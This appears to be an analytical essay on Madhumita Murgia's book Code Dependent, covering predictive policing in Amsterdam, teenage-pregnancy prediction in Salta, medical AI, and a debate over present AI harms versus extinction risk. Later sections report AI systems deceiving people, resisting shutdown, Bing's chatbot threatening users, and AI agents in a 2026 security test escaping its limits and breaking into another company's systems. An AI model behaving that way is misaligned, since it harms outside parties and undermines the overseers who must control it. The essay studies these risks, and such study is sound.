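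Both groups reoffended less often afterwards, but the fall was smaller among those on the Top600. For the most serious crimes, the rate stayed the same in the Top600 group and fell in the other. The city's own monitoring had shown reoffending down by 31% to 49%, but it had no comparison group and did not account for time in prison, when people have little chance to reoffend. After adjusting for prison time, the fall was 20%.

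The programme did not reduce crime and may have made things slightly worse. The researchers found close matches for only 43% of the Top600 group, and these were the less serious offenders, though looser matching that covered up to 90% gave the same result. Police surveillance is a harder problem, because officers watch people on the list more closely and may catch more of what they do. That would raise recorded crime even if the label led no boy to offend more.

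The study also covers the Top600, whereas Murgia's claim is about the Top400. People on the Top600 were on average 24 years old when they joined and had twelve criminal cases behind them, so a label probably affects them less than it would a 14-year-old truant. The label could do the truant more harm, as Murgia thinks, or the help that comes with it might do him more good. Her claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is still mostly interviews.

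The study did change policy. In February 2025 NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025) reported that the city would bring in a new method in 2026 and stop making the prevention of crime among younger siblings a formal aim, since this stigmatised them. *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from the neighbouring Municipality of Amstelveen, which takes part, adds that the new method would also replace the Top400, by then renamed Safe Alternative. Police, prisons and other partners would nominate people, and professionals would judge whether each case needed a coordinator. Coordinators had complained that the fixed criteria were too rigid. But parents will find it harder to challenge a professional's judgement than a count of arrests, which they can check, so the independent oversight that the councils have promised will be important.

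Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. Amsterdam could have argued that ProKid+ was legal under this rule because it did not rely solely on profiling but also required an arrest and a manual check. The ordinary Top400 count is probably not AI under the Act, since it only applies rules that people wrote. Statewatch's *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025) calls the ban "apparent" and reports that police forces across Europe still use such systems.

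### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

The government of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, tried to predict which girls would become pregnant. Its Ministry of Early Childhood worked with Microsoft on the project. Pablo Abeleira, the official behind it and a former data scientist, told Murgia that he wanted to direct help to poor families, often indigenous ones, in which girls had to start work early to support a child. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 188*, the system appeared in 2018, during the debate over decriminalising abortion, and used sensitive information such as disability. Abortion was illegal in most cases in Argentina until the end of 2020.

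Global Voices' *Decolonising AI* (2020) quotes a claim that the program could predict a girl's future five or six years ahead from just her name and address. Abeleira said that a pilot in the city of Salta had shown precision "close to 90%", according to the Transnational Institute (2023). If he meant the share of all predictions that were right, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if one girl in ten becomes pregnant, a program that flags nobody is right 90% of the time.

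The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, describes the model as a boosted decision tree, a long series of small flowcharts, each correcting some of the errors left by those before it. Eticas also gives a false-positive rate of 15%, which it defines as the share of the whole sample that the system wrongly labelled high-risk. By that definition, at most 85% of the predictions could have been right, so either the two figures measure different things or one of them is wrong.

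In 2018, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory found worse problems with the method. The developers had tested the model partly on near-copies of the records they had trained it on, which inflated the results. The data also came from a survey that asked whether girls were or had been pregnant, so the model learned to recognise existing pregnancies rather than predict new ones. Families have good reason to hide a teenage pregnancy from a government interviewer, especially where abortion is a crime, so the girls missing from the data were unlikely to be a random selection.

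Murgia found that nothing had come of the project in Salta. It stopped when Abeleira left government, and nobody used the data. She had expected something dystopian, with officials knocking on doors to tell parents that their daughter would soon be pregnant. Abeleira founded a start-up to sell the idea to other governments, and Murgia thought Microsoft may have gained some experience of working with public authorities. The families gained nothing. An older woman who had lived in one of the poor neighbourhoods for years walked Murgia round it and pointed out what it needed, such as better roads before the rains and somewhere for young people to meet.

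Even a perfect prediction would probably have added little in Salta. If a whole neighbourhood lacks basic services, ranking its girls by risk is useful only to a government that has some help to give but not enough for everyone. Salta's government had not arranged any help that depended on the ranking. The families had given the state intimate information about their daughters and got nothing in return.

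### Tuberculosis and knee pain

Medicine is the hopeful part of the book. Dr Ashita Singh works at a clinic in rural Maharashtra, in western India, that serves about a million people, most of them from an indigenous community. She was trying out software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Murgia told Hendrix that a cheap tool like this could quickly pick out those who most need care. Murgia also worried that the rich would keep their human doctors while the poor made do with software.

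The accuracy of such tools is fairly well known. In 2021 Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues published a test of five commercial products on the X-rays of nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the local radiologists who read the same images, with areas under the curve between about 0.85 and 0.91. Earlier that year, the World Health Organization had recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for screening people aged 15 and over.

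These scores are not far above ProKid's, and here too most flags can be wrong because the outcome is rare. The organisation's minimum target for a first-stage test was to catch 90% of cases and clear 70% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, of whom 10 have tuberculosis, a tool that just met the target would flag 9 of the sick and 297 of the healthy, so 97% of its flags would be wrong. But a flagged patient in a clinic like Singh's can give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which usually settles the question within days. No laboratory test could check a prediction that Diana's son would commit a robbery. Murgia describes the software as diagnosing tuberculosis, but its value is in deciding who gets the laboratory test. Where that test isn't available, the software's result could easily become the diagnosis.

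Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency doctor and AI researcher at Berkeley, used machine learning to study why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Doctors have often looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress. Obermeyer, Emma Pierson and three colleagues published their study in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. They used X-rays from more than 4,000 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient had reported, rather than the grade a radiologist would give, and tested it on about 1,300 patients whose images it had not seen.

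The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and other patients, and the network's score accounted for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore had a visible cause in the knee that the usual grading scale had missed. Doctors developed that scale in the 1950s, largely from white British patients. More than half of the difference in pain remained unexplained, and the study did not test whether anyone got better treatment as a result.

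Murgia told Hendrix that researchers could now look for what is biologically different about Black patients' knees. This goes further than the study, which found that the scale overlooks signs of painful damage that are more common in Black patients, not that their knees are inherently different.

The difference came from what the network was trained to predict. If Obermeyer's team had trained it on radiologists' grades, it would have learned their blind spot. ProKid's developers trained it to predict whom the police would register as a suspect, so if officers stopped some boys more readily than others, the tool would learn that pattern. The city pointed out that ProKid+ did not use ethnicity or postcode, but leaving these out does not solve the problem when the predicted outcome reflects the police's own habits.

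### How critics judged the book

*Code Dependent* was shortlisted for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction in 2024, which Naomi Klein's *Doppelganger* won (Five Books, *Books by Madhumita Murgia*). Publishers Weekly's review, *Code Dependent* (2024), praised the reporting as vivid and sympathetic and called the Salta program a "useless failure". The publisher, Pan Macmillan, also quotes warm reviews from the Guardian, the Telegraph and New Scientist, though publishers select the most favourable lines.

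Marie Oldfield was much less impressed. In the LSE Review of Books, she granted that the case studies were compelling but complained that Murgia never explained how she had chosen them and backed strong views with "cherry-picked research". Her criticism seems largely right. A reader of the Amsterdam chapter could easily conclude that machine learning drew up the city's lists, when it picked 125 people in a single trial. Salta is also an extreme case, and we can learn little from it about how a competent agency would use prediction. These objections don't make the stories untrue, but the stories are poor evidence of how often such things happen.

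Oldfield also wrote that Murgia makes technical errors, never defining "algorithm", misusing the term "clean data set" and describing machine learning models incorrectly. Oldfield did not explain what was wrong with the description of the models. The missing definition is a weakness, because readers need to know the difference between a count of arrests and a trained model to understand the Amsterdam case. Oldfield is right that poor data does not necessarily cause bias, but this hardly refutes Murgia, since poor data often does cause it.

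The least convincing criticism is that the book lacks balance. Murgia reported that Diana came to value the city's help, that labellers in Nairobi could pay for school and medical care, and that Singh and Obermeyer were using AI to help patients whom medicine had served badly. But Oldfield does identify one inconsistency. Murgia treats collecting faces for surveillance as an invasion of privacy, but according to Oldfield she does not mention consent when the data are patients' X-rays.

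## Present-day harms and existential risk in her work

Murgia thinks that people like Diana and the labellers in Nairobi get too little attention. In June 2024 she told Hendrix that "we" seemed much more comfortable discussing existential risk than asking how AI was already failing, whom it was harming and how to hold somebody accountable. She put this down largely to the people who build AI, who in her view would rather look further ahead and tend to overlook messy human problems.

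Murgia's claim is about attention. She did not tell Hendrix that the danger was unreal or that nobody should study it. Other critics have come closer to saying so, including Alex Hanna, whom Murgia had interviewed for her article on industrial capture and who wrote in 2023 with the linguist Emily Bender about "end-of-humanity hype". But Murgia placed extinction in "a far future", and her argument depends on this more than she acknowledged. Dealing with wrongful accusations and missing wages first makes sense if the danger is a century away, but is much harder to defend if it could be ten years away. She did not estimate how far off or how likely it was.

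### The ten questions

At the end of *Code Dependent*, Murgia offers ten questions to ask about AI systems. She took the idea from the DiVincenzo criteria, a short list of conditions for a working quantum computer, written long before anyone had a practical one. She told Hendrix that her questions sit above regulation and policy but should inform both.

Two of her questions are about the people whose work goes into AI. She asks what a fair worldwide wage for data labelling would be, and how companies should compensate the writers, musicians and others whose work they have scraped from the internet, largely for free. Other questions are about the people AI is used on. When software helps decide who gets benefits, extra hospital care or bail, she asks who is responsible for the outcome, whether the person can appeal, and whether there is a human alternative. She would also ask anyone about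 to introduce a system whether they are certain it follows the rules they would apply to any other device and, if they aren't, why they would introduce it.

People can ask all of these questions without first agreeing on how clever AI will become, which is a strength. A right to appeal would have helped several people in the book, and the EU now gives platform workers something close to one. But an appeal is only useful while somebody can still reverse the decision, so it offers little protection against a permanent loss of control over AI.

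The question about knowing for sure would stop most releases if it were applied strictly to frontier labs' newest models, because Murgia herself says that nobody can fully trace how deep learning gets from its data to its answers. She drew a milder conclusion, that companies could use such models to brainstorm or summarise meetings but should keep them away from decisions that deeply affect people until they know how to audit them. People who worry about extinction often want the same rule, that developers should show a system is safe before they release it.

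### Superintelligence on Tech Tonic

On 14 November 2023, Murgia and John Thornhill, the Financial Times' innovation editor, began a five-part series of the newspaper's podcast Tech Tonic about how close human-level AI was and whether "superintelligent" AI, far more capable than people, threatened humanity. For the first episode, *Superintelligent AI* (2023), they spoke to Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Bengio was worried about superintelligence, but LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, was not. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had been warning about it for more than two decades.

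In a position paper the month before, Bengio and his co-authors had warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and written that nobody knew how to align AI reliably with complex values, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Bengio was especially concerned that such systems might deceive people and try to preserve themselves.

Yudkowsky is far more certain of disaster. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), who disputes the argument, describes it in three steps: AI becomes able to improve itself, and the improvements speed up; this produces a superintelligence; and the superintelligence, whose goals differ from ours, kills us. Yudkowsky thinks the last step is close to inevitable with anything like present methods, because developers train these systems rather than designing them line by line and so can't choose exactly what goals they will have.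 He also thinks humanity would not get a second attempt. In March 2023 he called for an end to training large models.

LeCun told the FT that October that the debate was premature until somebody could design a system that learned as well as a cat, and that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. The second objection is more durable because it doesn't depend on how good the models are in any given year. But it doesn't answer Bengio's worry, because a system that doesn't want power can still resist being switched off if that would stop it from achieving its goal.

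In the next episode, Murgia and Thornhill asked why companies were building something they said they feared. The Financial Times lists the guests as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks, LeCun and Bender. Anthropic usually answers that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have cautious developers at the front. Every lab can make the same argument for itself, which helps explain the race that Murgia later wrote about. Another episode, about the ideas behind superintelligence, featured Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of those ideas and the founder of the institute where Hanna works.

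When Murgia complained about the conversation in 2024, she had recently helped to host it. The two are consistent, since a journalist can think a subject gets too much attention and still cover it fairly.

### The case for putting present harms first

Meredith Whittaker, who had disagreed with Nur Ahmed over public data centres in Murgia's first big article, makes the moral case for addressing present-day harms. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces part of her interview with Slate, in which she said that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people are already at risk from AI systems. She argued that waiting for a threat that also includes the most privileged person in the world implies that these groups' troubles don't matter until then.

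This is a powerful complaint about who gets heard, but it is less fair as a description of people like Bengio. They want governments to act before the threat arrives, and extinction would also kill everyone on Whittaker's list.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more practical case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Three of the four worked at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and the other at Google. They wrote in Noema shortly after Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accepted that some research on extinction was worthwhile, but objected to the word "priority" because governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money and researchers have limited time.

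They also thought there would be plenty of warning. AI depends on people for power stations, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep us alive. That would change only if machines could run everything from mining to chip-making, and each big step towards this would be a checkpoint where people could intervene. The argument is useful because anyone can watch for the checkpoints. Its weakness is the assumption that people would stop at them. Murgia told Hendrix how difficult it was to go slowly with so much money at stake in the race between companies, and between America and China.

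Their best example of a conflict is open models, which anyone can download. A government worried about runaway AI might restrict them, which could make AI less transparent and protect the biggest companies from competition. A measure meant to prevent extinction could therefore directly worsen a problem Murgia has written about since 2023.

Richards and colleagues compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, make a similar objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that if you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, nothing that happens to people today can outweigh the result. They add that the 1% is only somebody's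 opinion.

But the expected number of deaths is very large even without counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive now means 80 million expected deaths, and even a one-in-ten-thousand chance means 800,000. Many specialists put the risk well above 1%. The median machine-learning researcher in one large survey gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Such estimates may be badly wrong, as Müller and Spielkamp say, but they could be too low as well as too high. The comparison with Pascal works only for someone who already thinks the probability is tiny, and the two sides disagree mainly about that probability.

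Müller and Spielkamp's other objection, that basic rights should not be traded for a larger benefit elsewhere, is harder to answer with arithmetic. On that view, the city of Amsterdam owed Diana an explanation whatever the odds of extinction. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide a research budget once it has respected everybody's rights.

### The case for working on both

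Jan Brauner and Alan Chan had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. Their TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), replied to the charge of distraction and argued that the two kinds of danger have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They cite American healthcare software that was supposed to direct care to the sickest patients but used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. Ziad Obermeyer, whose research on knee pain is in Murgia's book, led the study that exposed this.

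The other cause is competition without much accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to push companies to hand more and more decisions to systems that may one day be more capable than people.

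They proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's effects on society. Murgia could support most of these proposals, which overlap closely with her questions about who is responsible and who checks the results.

Brauner and Chan admit that the overlap between present-day harms and existential risk has limits. A fair wage in Nairobi would not help control a superintelligence, and research on supervising systems cleverer than their supervisors would not have got Armin Samii his $4. The shared causes are a good reason for the two camps to support the same audits and laws, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on the problems they don't share.

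### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction argument into two steps. In this version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. Both steps need evidence. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the speed of development then made people afraid.

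In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how such warnings affect individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years or how much they would matter.

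The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February 2024) | +0.12 |
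| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May 2024) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May 2024) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many would pass the usual significance test by luck. After they corrected for this, the fall was borderline significant, and it disappeared in the larger repeat. The one clearly significant change in the table is the rise of 0.18, so if anything the warnings made people slightly more worried about present harms. Participants also consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

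That last result counts against Murgia's claim if her "we" meant the public. Americans were already more worried about bias, misinformation and jobs than about extinction when the final experiment went out on 13 June 2024, five days before Hendrix published the interview with Murgia. But she was mainly describing the people who make AI, and the Zurich researchers did not survey them.

A more basic limit of the experiments is that participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. They could give both extinction and job losses a high score, whereas a minister with time for one bill, or an editor with one front page, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

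The evidence on money and law is patchy. Müller and Spielkamp say that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336m to AI safety research focused on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend. Funding for work on present harms also grew. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a grant worth almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200m for work on AI's effects on the public. Nobody can say whether these foundations would have given more if no one had mentioned extinction.

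At the British government's AI Safety Summit the same month, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extreme danger, which fits Murgia's complaint. But the EU's AI Act and its directive on platform work, both adopted in 2024, address harms of the kind she describes. The European Commission had proposed both laws in 2021, before the alarm began, which weakens them as evidence against her complaint. Murgia may be right about some summits and some funders, but the general claim that fear of extinction crowds out everything else has little support.

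### Could present-day harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some philosophers doubt that present-day harms and existential risk are separate subjects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that existing AI could make other existential risks worse through its effects on politics and society. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a path to catastrophe in which no superintelligence seizes power. He assumes that many governments and companies still share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a single goal without limit.

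His argument then holds only if AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons and unemployment; these harms make each other much worse; and their combined effect is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

An invented example shows the middle step. If a cyberattack closes hospitals for a week and a wave of false news reports spreads during the same epidemic, people can't get treatment and don't believe the official advice. Many more of them die than if the attack and the false reports had happened separately. Müller and Spielkamp suggest a slower sequence, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with an existential threat when one arrives.

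The last step is the hardest to defend, because societies have survived simultaneous wars, plagues and economic collapses, and harm often prompts a correction, as when Amsterdam abandoned its algorithm. Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to study, which seems reasonable.

Most of the harms in *Code Dependent* would play little part in an existential catastrophe. Underpaying Uber couriers, for example, does not threaten human survival. The exception is Murgia's chapter on Xinjiang. Bales's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as well as extinction, and a state that can recognise every face and read every message would be unusually difficult to overthrow. Murgia rightly presents Xinjiang as a present-day harm to Uyghurs, but it may also be the strongest evidence in her book about existential risk. She and Bales both worry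 a great deal about concentrated power.

### What has changed since 2024

While promoting the book, Murgia told an audience in New Delhi that AI was "neither artificial nor intelligent", a phrase the researcher Kate Crawford had used before. According to ThePrint, she said that AI works with statistics and entirely lacks what people mean by intelligence, such as the ability to reason, make decisions and feel. By "not artificial" she meant that AI depends on human labour, and this part of the claim has held up reasonably well.

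The part about reasoning has not. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof, guided the company's AI, Claude, through much of the work. The proof isn't evidence about whether AI has feelings, but a system that can do this can reason in any sense that matters for what it might do to us.

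Her case for attending to present harms still holds despite this mistake, because it never depended on AI being unintelligent. ProKid used simple arithmetic, and it still put children on a list. LeCun, and Richards and colleagues, have more to reconsider, because their reassurances in 2023 rested partly on what AI could not yet do.

The phrase "far future" is also out of date. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test got beyond the limits of the test and broke into another company's systems, as the evaluation group METR described that August. This was a failure to control AI that had a real victim, though it was a long way from extinction, and it would fit equally well in a book about present-day harms or a paper about existential risk.

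Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because research at LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025, pointed to a technical solution to the biggest dangers.

Public discussion also moved away from existential risk. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how people had begun using AI for work, school and birthday parties and had stopped talking about the end of the world. If that talk had been crowding out present harms in 2024, those harms should have gained attention as it faded, though this would need checking. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve the public in AI policy, found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting campaigns, while concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental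 health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to want more stories like Murgia's.

Murgia does not seem to have made a new public statement about existential risk in 2025 or 2026. The closest she came was her September 2026 article on the race between OpenAI and Anthropic. She had described such a race to Hendrix two years earlier, so the article is at most a change of emphasis. Her new job lets her help decide how much of the FT's technology coverage goes to present-day harms and how much to existential risk.
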